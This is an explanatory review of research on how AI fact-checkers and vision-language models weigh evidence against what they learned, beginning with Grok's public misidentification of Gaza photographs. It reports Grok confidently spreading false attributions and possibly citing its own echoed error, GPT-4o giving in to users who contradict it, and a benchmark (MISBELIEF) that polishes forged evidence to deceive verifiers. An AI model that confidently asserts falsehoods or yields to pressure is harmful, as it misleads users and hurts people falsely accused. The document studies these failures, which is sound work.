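A detector can also discount evidence because of its source. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed Dirga to a line in Grok's published prompt instructing it to assume "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". He suspected this contributed to the error over the girl in Gaza City. It may have, but Grok cited Reuters to support its wrong answer, so a general distrust of the media doesn't explain why it relied on one news agency's supposed record over another's real one.

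### What the errors did in public

Grok's error about Yazan led users to accuse Libération of manipulation, and its error about Mariam led others to accuse Caron of spreading disinformation. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that users filled the replies to Sanders's post with Grok's claim that the pictures were unrelated to Gaza. Helena Ferro Gouveia, an international affairs analyst, had also said that a picture of Yazan came from Yemen. She told Lusa that her source was a German journalist's post and that Grok had validated it, but acknowledged that the source might have been wrong.

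Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences. These errors reached more people because users copied them, including to Facebook, where one user posted the Iraq story as a correction of the true caption.

The copies may also have affected Grok, which draws on current discussions on X when it writes replies. One of its wrong answers about the girl in Gaza City cited "multiple fact-checks". None of the reports identifies them, but if they included posts repeating Grok's earlier claim, Grok was citing its own mistake as independent confirmation.

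## Multimodal models given facts that contradict what they learned

Grok's public replies did not show whether an error came from stored knowledge or from a bad search. In a controlled test, researchers can ask a model a question without evidence, then ask again with text that contradicts its answer. Jia, Du and colleagues built such a test for multimodal models, MMKC-Bench, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026 in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*.

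### How MMKC-Bench builds a conflict

The researchers collected images of well-known people, buildings, brands and other subjects, with short descriptions, and had a language model change one thing in each description. People then checked the results. The nearly 1,600 items fall into three types. In 757, the altered text gives the wrong name for whatever the image shows. Another 669 keep the right name but change a fact about a person or brand, such as a birth year or a founder. The other 147 misstate what a gesture, expression, movement or symbol means, for example by describing an "OK" sign as a gesture of rejection.

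Jia and colleagues tested ten models: Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 in four sizes each, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model first answered every question without the altered text, and the researchers treated that answer as the model's stored knowledge. The model then received the altered text with another image of the same subject and answered again. The researchers measured how often the second answer repeated the first, how often it matched the altered text, and how often it did neither.

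One item is about Elon Musk, originally described as an American businessman born in 1971. An altered version changes only the birth year, to 1974, and a second version gives 1979. The model has to give the birth year of the person in the image. If it answers 1971 both times, it counts as keeping to its internal knowledge, and if it switches to 1974, it counts as following the external evidence.

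In another item, a photograph of the Sydney Opera House comes with text that names it as the Eiffel Tower and then describes the Eiffel Tower as an Australian landmark. A good fact-checker would also ignore that text. All the contradicting text in MMKC-Bench is altered, so a model that gives up a correct answer has made a harmful flip, and the share of repeated answers is close to a persistence rate. MMKC-Bench has no correction rate because it never gives correct evidence to a model that was wrong, so it can't detect stubbornness as defined here.

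### Memory, or just looking at the picture

The table shows the models' multiple-choice results with one altered description, and their accuracy in detecting whether a description conflicted with what they had learned.

| Model | Kept its answer | Followed altered text | Neither | Accuracy at detecting conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 30% | 3% | 79% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49% | 41% | 9% | 75% |
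| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 27% | 7% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 27% | 8% | 78% |

All four kept their answers more often than they followed the text, and larger Qwen models kept theirs more often than smaller ones. Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models recognise conflicts but favour what they learned in training, whereas earlier work found text-only models quite receptive to outside evidence. They suggest that training mostly on isolated image-caption pairs gives multimodal models little practice at combining sources.

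The results by type make this conclusion less certain. When the text gives the wrong name for a building or the wrong meaning for a gesture, the image contradicts it too, so a model that answers "Sydney Opera House" may be relying on the photograph rather than on memory. Only the altered facts test memory against text without help from the image. On these, the four models kept 46% to 56% of their answers and followed the text in 41% to 48% of cases. When they had to write an answer instead of choosing one, three of the four followed the altered fact more often than they kept their own answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it in 62% of cases and kept its own answer in 26%.

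The kind of fact mattered even more. In the multiple-choice test, the models accepted altered birth years 64% to 96% of the time, but altered occupations only 2% to 11% of the time. Jia and colleagues regard the models' readiness to accept false birth years as a weakness. But deferring could be reasonable if the source is more reliable than the model's memory, and 1974 is a plausible birth year for Musk. The altered occupations are much less plausible. An earlier version of the paper (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for generating them, with examples that turn Musk into a singer and a chef. A source that says this about someone so famous loses credibility. MMKC-Bench doesn't record how confident the models were in their first answers, so we can't tell whether they weighed the source's credibility against their own memory or were just inconsistent.

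### Noticing a conflict and settling it

For the detection scores in the table, the models were given a description that was either altered or unaltered and answered yes or no to whether it contained a conflict. Guessing would score 50%. The averages include some poor results. InternVL3-8B correctly reported no conflict for 95% of the unaltered names but detected only 44% of the wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 87% of wrong names but only 51% of altered facts.

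Recognising a conflict and deciding which side is right are separate abilities. GPT-4o mini flagged 76% of the altered facts but followed 43% of them in the multiple-choice test. These figures add up to 119%, so if both tests used the same items, it must have followed at least 19% of the altered facts even though it could recognise them as conflicting. A verifier might make the opposite mistake, noticing that accurate evidence contradicts its verdict but keeping the verdict.

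Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, found a similar gap in three open models. They trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activations, when it was relying on contradictory information. The classifiers scored 93% to 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. But when the researchers intervened to change which source a model followed, strengthening its existing preference was far easier than reversing it, so a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a classifier can read from its activations.

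### What happens when the evidence is true

Moratelli, Davis and colleagues come closer to measuring correction in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). They selected 2,775 questions, most of them about an image, that four open models had all answered wrongly. They then gave the models accurate evidence and told them to rely only on it. The four models answered about 60% to 64% of the questions correctly. This resembles a correction rate, but it is somewhat inflated because the researchers had discarded questions that all four models still got wrong with the evidence.

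The models declined to answer another 5% to 16% of the questions and got 23% to 34% wrong. Those wrong answers are an upper limit on how often the models stuck to what they had learned, because some must be misreadings. The study doesn't report how many repeated the original mistake. GPT-5, which wasn't used to choose the questions, did better, with 73% right and 13% wrong, but it could already answer about 24% of them correctly.

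### False text against a true image

Newer models can also fail in the other direction. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired each of 499 images of scenes that defy common sense with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with the image alone and 7.9% when the false sentence was added, although the prompt told it to prioritize the image. It scored 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the sentence and then compared the two.

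This looks like the reverse of the MMKC-Bench result, but stored knowledge may have contributed to both. The text in MMKC-Bench contradicts what the model learned, whereas Lai and Huang's false sentences agree with it, so both the text and GPT-5.1's expectations conflicted with the image. The effect also varies widely. GPT-5.1 scored 68% on 100 of the images when the false sentences were rewritten by GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 8.6% to 52.3% when the original false sentences were added, though the instruction to put the image first may explain some of that gain.

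The format of the evidence can affect whether a model follows it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted their stored knowledge, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text. They kept only questions that a model had answered identically five times without evidence, a check they note some earlier studies had skipped. On one of two question sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it came as a picture, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. Two older LLaVA models followed ordinary text more often. Lee and colleagues then showed the models a text and a picture that supported different wrong answers. On the same question set, reversing the order changed which format 8 of the 13 models favoured overall. The content was the same in both orders, so a difference in reliability can't explain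 the change.

### XFacta: evidence for the caption, none for the photograph

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that MMKC-Bench's conflicts are artificial. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses posts collected from X instead. Its data set, XFacta, contains 1,200 real posts from news organisations and 1,200 fake ones that BBC journalists or X users writing community notes had flagged. All the posts date from January 2024 or later, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so GPT-4o can't easily recognise the stories from memory.

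Xiao and colleagues used 120 real and 120 fake posts to compare ways of finding evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy. The last two columns cover only fake posts that use a genuine photograph from a different event, which researchers call "out of context".

| Evidence | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Out-of-context images | Average confidence on these (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
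| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% | 77 |
| Web text found with the caption | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 84 |
| Web text found with the image | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 85 |
| Web text found with GPT-4o's own questions | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 89 |

Searching the web for the caption raised overall accuracy by 16 points, adding 56 correct verdicts on real posts but losing 17 on fake ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to images used out of context. Suppose a caption describes a real storm but the photograph shows a storm from another year. A search for the caption finds many reports that confirm the storm but none that mention the photograph. GPT-4o treats this support for the caption as support for the whole post and drops its correct verdict of "fake".

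Without evidence, GPT-4o also called half of the real posts fake, so many of its first verdicts on fakes were correct simply because it answered "fake" so often. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which tended to answer "real" from the start, had fewer correct "fake" verdicts to lose, and the same kind of evidence hardly changed its accuracy on fakes (65.0% to 64.2%).

A caption search can justify changing a verdict from "fake" to "real" only if the photograph was already likely enough to show the event. A post of this kind is sound only if the event happened and the photograph shows it. Suppose a detector assigns the event a 70% probability and, if it happened, a 60% probability that the photograph shows it. Its confidence in the post is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so it answers "fake". If news reports raise the event's probability to 98%, its confidence in the post rises to 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%, and the verdict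 changes to "real", as an ideal reasoner's would. But its confidence could never pass 60%, however many reports it found, because none of them bears on the photograph. If the photograph had started with only a 40% chance of showing the event, confidence in the post could never pass 40%, so no amount of evidence for the event could justify the change.

GPT-4o became more confident as it became less accurate on these posts. The questions it wrote for itself had the worst effect, with 60.4% accuracy at an average confidence of 89. Xiao and colleagues found that most of these questions just paraphrased the caption. They also found that questions that missed the actual reason a post was fake could lead to evidence that made GPT-4o confidently wrong.

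Searching with the image is more useful here because it finds pages that contain the same photograph, often with its original date and place. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the results of both searches. It correctly identified 78.3% of the fakes when it processed all the evidence together and 90.8% when it assessed each kind of evidence separately before combining them, but the second method lowered accuracy on real posts from 98.3% to 91.7%. Some of the new errors were posts in which a news organisation had illustrated a true story with a picture from another event. GPT-4o had detected a real mismatch, but these posts aren't labelled as misinformation in the data set because nobody meant to mislead.

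### Does the evidence concern this image?

A multimodal verifier must establish that evidence is about the particular image before it can decide how much weight to give it. A text fact-checker also has to make sure that a document is about the right person and event, but a written claim usually contains names and dates it can match, while a photograph rarely does. A multimodal verifier can also miss a link that exists, as Grok may have done with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas.

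*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of an aerial photograph of a flood with a made-up caption placing it in "City A" in 2025. A report of flooding in City A doesn't prove the caption, because nothing connects the report to the photograph. The record of the photograph's origin disproves the caption, because it shows that the photograph was taken in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018. Ni's detector separately estimates whether a post is false and whether there is enough evidence to decide, and it can decline to give a verdict. On XFacta it reached 86.4% accuracy, against 81.0% for a comparable model with the same evidence but without the added components.

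Ni also added misleadingly similar material to the evidence for 600 posts from three data sets. The detector's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.5%, and the comparable model's fell from 80.5% to 69.4%. People also find it hard to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Two reviewers both checked 600 sets of evidence from a separate collection used to develop the detector, and they agreed on only 82% of them.

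## Text fact-checkers tested by what they believed before the evidence

A fact-checker that reads only text doesn't have to match a document to a photograph, so a failure to match them can't explain why it keeps a wrong verdict despite accurate evidence. Sun and colleagues tested seven language models with evidence that contradicted each model's first verdict. They used both true and false evidence, whereas MMKC-Bench used only false text.

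### Four starting points, two kinds of evidence

The claims come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and from QuanTemp, a collection of claims about numbers. Each verifier first judged every claim repeatedly without evidence, answering "support" or "refute". Consistent verdicts count as confident and inconsistent ones as uncertain, and either kind can be right or wrong, so each claim falls into one of four states.

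If the first verdict was wrong, the verifier then received accurate evidence. If it was right, the verifier received evidence that GPT-4o had altered, either by swapping names, places and dates or by rewriting the text to contradict the original. Three annotators checked 100 altered texts and found that 88% were misleading in the intended way. Some of the others may describe a different event. One printed example changes a report of American strikes on Yemen in March 2025 to one of strikes on Oman in March 2026. A careful reader could take these for separate events and keep the original verdict.

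Besides the correction rate (C) and the persistence rate (R), Sun and colleagues report the "odds of influence", the number of verdicts that change for each one that stays. For initially wrong verdicts it is C / (1 − C), and for initially right ones it is (1 − R) / R. A correction rate of 25%, for example, gives odds of one to three. A good verifier has high odds when it starts out wrong and low odds when it starts out right.

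### How many verdicts stayed wrong

The table combines confident and uncertain verdicts. The third column shows each verifier's share of wrong verdicts after accurate evidence, divided by its share before. The last column shows the same ratio for right verdicts and misleading evidence.

| Verifier | Right without evidence | Wrong verdicts that stayed wrong | Right verdicts that stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|
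| Phi-4 | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 66% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 68% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 73% | 40% |

Even the verifiers that were easiest to correct kept nearly half of their wrong verdicts, and GPT-4o mini kept almost three quarters. The multimodal models in Moratelli and colleagues' test kept far fewer of their wrong answers, 23% to 34%, but that test used a more favourable selection of questions.

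Not all of these verdicts are stubborn, because accurate evidence isn't always enough to settle a claim. The annotators checked the altered texts, but not whether the accurate ones settled the claim. In the printed examples, the quality of the accurate evidence varies. In one, a verifier was split five to five on a claim that the US national debt had risen 23% under Barack Obama. After reading that the debt had grown from $10.63 trillion to $19.96 trillion, it rejected the claim in all ten runs. In another, most of the "accurate" evidence for a claim that trade agreements had cost Michigan 160,000 jobs repeats the claim almost word for word, so a verifier would have good reason to give it little weight.

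The rows are also hard to compare because each verifier was corrected on its own mistakes. Qwen3-32B was wrong on only 12% of the claims, which may have been the hardest ones, and its rates varied widely between runs. Mistral 7B was wrong on 85% of yes/no questions, far more than guessing would produce, so its row may reflect some other problem.

The effect of confidence is more consistent. All seven verifiers corrected a smaller share of their confident mistakes than of their uncertain ones. GPT-4o mini corrected 25% of its confident mistakes and 58% of its uncertain ones, and DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% and 67%, though for Mistral 7B the difference was only one percentage point. GPT-4o mini's accuracy did not justify its confidence. It gave the same verdict in every run on 96% of the claims, but the published shares imply that it was right on just 65% of those. It should therefore have deferred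 to any source that is right more often than that, as evidence gathered for a published fact-check normally would be.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B also kept far more of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones. Simple attachment to a first verdict should preserve both equally, so the difference may come from the quality of the evidence. GPT-4o wrote the misleading texts specifically to contradict the claims, whereas the accurate evidence was sometimes a jumble of web fragments. Most of the verifiers also gave up more right verdicts when GPT-4o had rewritten the meaning of a text than when it had only swapped details.

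*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* used a different kind of test and found that every model, on average, became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after refuting ones. This suggests that models can usually distinguish supporting evidence from refuting evidence. If fact-checkers behave similarly, many unchanged verdicts come from giving evidence too little weight rather than from misreading it.

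### The same verifier on other claims

A verifier's correction rate can vary widely with the kind of claim. Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. They kept only the claims that the models wrongly rejected when given no evidence, then supplied the source articles. Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its verdicts, compared with 34% in the main test, and Qwen3-32B corrected 89%, compared with 32%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 did worse than in the main test. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 26%, compared with 52%, and Phi-4 corrected 25%, compared with 53%.

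Sun and colleagues conclude that most models accept new information more readily than they revise a mistaken belief. One of their examples, GPT-4o mini, is weaker evidence for this than the reported odds suggest. They report its odds of influence on uncertain verdicts as 9.23 for new events and 0.35 in the main test, but the correction rates in the same table (68% and 58%) imply odds of 2.15 and 1.36.

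The high scores also have a simpler possible explanation. Every new claim in the test was true, so a verifier that answered "support" whenever it received a related article would have scored 100%. Llama 3 8B may have done something close to this, since it was also the verifier most often fooled by misleading evidence.

On a set of health claims with more than two possible verdicts, Llama 3 8B corrected 74% of its confident mistakes but only 55% of its uncertain ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Llama 3 70B was both easier to correct and harder to mislead than the 8B model, so a verifier can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

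### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

Removing the evidence is another way to test whether a verdict depends on it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave verifiers a claim and a list of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A verifier that relies only on the evidence should soon answer "not enough information".

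The table shows how much of its initial accuracy each verifier kept. A lower figure means the verdicts depended more on the evidence. FEVER contains claims checked against Wikipedia, and SciFact contains scientific claims checked against research abstracts.

| Verifier | FEVER, one deletion | FEVER, four deletions | SciFact, four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% | 1% |
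| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 2% |

One verifier accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence was deleted, it kept the verdict and cited an unrelated sentence. Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence provided. The results at least show heavy reliance on stored knowledge for Llama 3.1 8B on well-known Wikipedia facts. They don't support such a broad conclusion for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or for any of these models on SciFact, where the models kept few of their verdicts after four deletions.

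The figures after one deletion are especially hard to interpret, because the remaining sentences may still have supported the claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim, not every sentence that bears on it. The verdicts that survived were also right. A verifier that knows where Queen was formed is not being stubborn when it says so without a source, although it is ignoring the instruction to judge only by the evidence. The test therefore shows that some verdicts don't need their evidence, but not that they would survive evidence against them. (The same researchers trained verifiers to withdraw such verdicts.)

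### What a 73.3% overlap can prove

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a model works differently when it checks a claim against evidence than when it relies on memory. They ran the model once with the evidence and told it to use nothing else, and once with only the claim and told it to use general knowledge. In each condition, they ranked the model's neurons, its small computing units, by activity and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of the total. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

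The 73.3% overlap shows that the model uses many of the same neurons in both conditions, but those neurons don't necessarily store facts, since both tasks also require the model to read English, interpret a claim and produce a verdict. The overlap also isn't clearly high. If each set contained 85% of all neurons, two sets chosen at random would share about 74% of their combined members. Measuring the overlap with an unrelated task would help show whether 73.3% is high.

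Deng and colleagues base their conclusion about stored knowledge mainly on neurons that are active for only one of the two prompts, either with or without evidence. They argue that neurons active only without evidence reflect what the model learned in training. But the prompts also differ in length and instructions, and those differences alone could activate different neurons. A stronger test would switch off the neurons attributed to memory and check whether the verdicts then followed the evidence more closely.

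A second measurement tracked the model's internal state as evidence was deleted from the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state moved towards the one it had when working from memory, quite sharply on FEVER but only slightly on SciFact. This fits the model returning to stored knowledge. But each deletion also made the prompt more like the one without evidence, so some movement in that direction would be expected anyway.

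### When the withdrawal is announced

Models can behave very differently when told that evidence no longer holds. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open models a simple selection problem. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. After the models chose B, the researchers withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right answer because it had the highest score.

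All the models had answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in only 46.7% of cases where the answer should have stayed the same, but in 93.1% of cases where it should have changed. When the models wrote out a short reason first, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. They also abandoned justified conclusions on two sets of logic problems. On a fourth task, which involved tracking events, they did slightly worse when the answer should have changed.

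Two differences between the experiments may explain why a verdict can survive the loss of its evidence in one and collapse in the other, even though both call for the same check of what remains. A model can't have learned candidate B's score in training, but it might have learned that the claims used by Deng and colleagues were true. The withdrawal is also a conspicuous message that arrives after the model's answer, and the model may treat it as a hint that the answer was wrong, whereas Deng and colleagues deleted sentences without comment.

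### Different documents, similar totals

A fact-checking system can also return much the same mix of verdicts even when it retrieves quite different documents. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, a system that first has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim. It uses this article to search for real documents, then judges the claim. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced account, and ran a separate search for each.

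About half of the retrieved documents appeared in only one condition, but verdicts changed little across the 500 claims. Asking for supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4%, and no other condition changed any category by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund describe the final step as remarkably robust.

That stability applies only to the totals, where opposite changes on individual claims would cancel out. The documents may also have contained the same facts in different words, in which case the verdicts should not have changed. The attempt to bias the search partly failed, because the model refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

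Most of the stability is unlikely to come from Llama 3.1 8B keeping the verdicts it gave from memory, because those matched the full system's verdicts on only 31.2% of the claims. Without any documents, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 235 claims, while the full system did so for 12. The full system rejected 81% of the claims that the model had rejected from memory, but it rejected 67% of all claims, so most of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

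### Evidence written to deceive

A verifier that accepted every correction would be easy to exploit. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a test called MISBELIEF to measure this risk. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into false claims at three levels of difficulty, then wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim. In further rounds, it assessed whether each piece looked authentic and rewrote it to fix any weaknesses.

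One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones across Latin America. The first piece of evidence was a social media comment from someone expecting to be offline. After three rounds, the evidence had become a report on Chile's national television channel in which local astronomers explained the danger.

The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or less counted as correct. On the hardest claims, evidence from the third round cut accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% relative to the score without evidence. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 25.6%. The unpolished first drafts had far less effect, and with them GPT-5's accuracy rose slightly, to 99.0%. Reasoning didn't prevent the drop, and Qwen-turbo scored 29.4% with reasoning mode on and 55.0% with it off.

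These results show how much damage good forgeries can do, but they exaggerate how gullible the models are. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt also asked the models to rate their belief "based on the provided evidence" and gave them no way to check that evidence. If a national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers about the danger, the claim would deserve to be taken more seriously. Many of the changes were harmful flips, but some were reasonable responses to the text the models had.

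Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which another model analyses the purpose of each piece of evidence and adds a warning. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's accuracy on the hardest claims rose from 25.6% to 64.4%. But the test lacked true claims and genuine evidence, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would also make GPT-5 reject sound corrections.

### How reliable must the evidence be?

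Whether a stubborn or a pliable verifier does better depends on the evidence it will receive. Suppose a verifier is right on a share A of claims before it sees any evidence, and a share q of the evidence is accurate. With accurate evidence, it keeps its right verdicts and corrects a share C of the wrong ones. With misleading evidence, it keeps only a share R of its right verdicts. Its final accuracy is then

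q[A + (1 − A)C] + (1 − q)AR.

This assumes that a verifier never switches from a right verdict to a wrong one after seeing accurate evidence, or from a wrong verdict to a right one after seeing misleading evidence. The table compares two verifiers that each judge 70% of claims correctly without evidence.

| Verifier | 90% of evidence accurate | 50% of evidence accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn (C = 0.5, R = 0.6) | 80.7% | 63.5% |
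| Pliable (C = 0.9, R = 0.3) | 89.4% | 59.0% |

The pliable verifier is more accurate than the other when more than about 64% of the evidence is accurate. Below that point, the right verdicts it loses outnumber the extra mistakes it corrects. When half of the evidence is misleading, both verifiers would be more accurate without the search, at their original 70%.

A verifier that is already accurate needs more accurate evidence, because it has more correct verdicts that wrong evidence could overturn. If both verifiers started at 90% accuracy, the one that changes its verdicts more readily would end up more accurate than the other only if more than 87% of the evidence was accurate.

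The same formula gives the share of evidence that must be accurate for evidence to help the verifiers that Sun and colleagues tested. That share must exceed about 55% for DeepSeek-V3, 79% for GPT-4o mini and 92% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's threshold is the highest because it was right so often without evidence and lost about half of its correct verdicts when shown misleading texts. These thresholds are rough, since real misleading evidence is rarely a rewritten version of the correct source.

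*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence selected by human annotators than with documents found by search. Compared with no evidence, the search results improved verdicts on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, but made them worse on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims. Much of the shortfall may come from documents that are irrelevant rather than false, and the formula doesn't cover irrelevant documents.

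Sun and colleagues propose a simple method for deciding case by case whether a verifier should trust the evidence. The model judges a claim five times with the evidence and five times without it, and the method measures how much the probability it gives to "true" varies within each set of runs. If that probability varies much more with the evidence, the method keeps the verdict from memory; otherwise it uses the verdict with evidence. In a test with equal amounts of accurate and misleading evidence, six models reached 57% to 63% accuracy. Mistral 7B gained almost 7 points over the best alternative, but GPT-4o mini gained only 0.1.

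The method can prevent some harmful flips, but it can't fix a wrong verdict that the model keeps despite correct evidence. It only chooses between the model's verdicts with and without the evidence, and in this case both are the same wrong answer.

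## One model both stubborn and easily swayed: the advice experiments

In the fact-checking tests, Llama 3 8B kept about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts when given accurate evidence, and gave up more than two-thirds of its right ones when given misleading evidence. It was both too stubborn and too easily swayed. Kumaran and colleagues, whose study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found both faults in one model and measured them separately.

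### Hiding a model's answer from itself

The study's main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In each trial it chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, and Gemma chose correctly about three times in four.

A second prompt then gave Gemma advice from another language model. The prompt stated that model's accuracy (from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten) and either reported that it agreed with Gemma, reported that it disagreed, or blanked out its answer. Kumaran and colleagues also either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". These combinations made 36 versions of each of 2,000 questions. Gemma gave a final answer to each version.

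The experiment wouldn't work with people, because they remember what they have just answered. A language model's only record of its answer is in its input, so researchers can delete the answer there and still know what it was and how confident the model had been.

They read that confidence from the model's output probabilities. Before a language model writes "a" or "b", it gives each possible next piece of text a raw score. The scores x for the two letters become a probability through this formula:

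confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / [exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ)]

The temperature, τ, controls how much a lead in score raises confidence. At τ = 1, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 other questions to find the value at which confidence best matched accuracy. They arrived at 3.3, where the same lead gives 82%. Confidence and accuracy still differed by about 9 percentage points on average.

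The ideal Bayesian observer starts with this confidence and updates it using the advice's stated accuracy, as with the tool in the caption example. When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its final confidence matched the observer's almost exactly, so asking the question twice did not in itself distort its confidence.

### Two errors in opposite directions

When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's final answer differed from it in 32.5% of trials. When the answer was visible, the figure was 13.1%, and every one of those changes followed opposing advice. With opposing advice alone, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. (A small part of the 32.5% is noise. With no advice and nothing to see, Gemma was just answering the question again, and the averages imply that it gave a different answer roughly 12% of the time.)

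Gemma's confidence rose by about 21 percentage points when it could see its own answer. This is choice-supportive bias. The increase should have been zero, because the answer contained no information that Gemma couldn't work out again.

Opposing advice also had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice. Weak advice can dominate the 2.58 figure, because it is an average of ratios and the correct movement for weak advice is small. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers are easier to interpret. Advice should overturn an answer only if its accuracy exceeds the model's confidence, so advice with 50% accuracy, which is chance here, should overturn nothing. Yet Gemma followed such advice more than half the time when its own confidence was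 below 77%. The switching point was 92% for advice with 60% accuracy and 96% for advice with 70% accuracy.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and advice with 70% accuracy contradicts it. Its confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%, so it should keep the answer. If the average figures apply, its confidence falls 2.58 times as much when its answer is hidden, to about 37%, and it switches. When the answer is visible, Gemma still gives the advice about double the weight it should, which lowers its confidence to 46%, but the 21-point bonus raises it to 67%. Gemma correctly keeps its answer in this case because the bonus happens to offset the extra weight it gives the advice.

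Across the whole experiment, when Gemma received opposing advice, it ended up on average 9 points overconfident if its first answer was visible and 30 points underconfident if that answer was hidden. Hiding a verifier's first verdict to correct overconfidence can therefore make it underconfident instead.

Three other models showed the same biases, in different proportions. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were given a harder version of the task, with options that were closer together. OpenAI doesn't release the scores needed to measure o1-preview's confidence.

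| Model | Changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, first answer visible | Movement in confidence relative to Bayes' rule (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when that answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible, but seeing the answer barely reduced changes once someone disagreed. GPT-4o would therefore rarely have changed its answer for a user who asked it to double-check, but would have easily given in to one who contradicted it.

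### Whose answer it was

The visible-answer effect might come from Gemma repeating the letter in front of it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question Gemma always gets right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own answers, so it was clearly reading the question. The test is weaker evidence about harder questions, where Gemma has no firm answer to check the letter against and could copy more often.

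The researchers ran a second control to test whether text in the prompt outweighs stored knowledge. They invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the input. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The first answer had nearly as much influence as before. This setup is closer to that of a fact-checker, which also has its documents in the input.

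In the third control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than ordinary anchoring, in which any earlier answer should have some influence.

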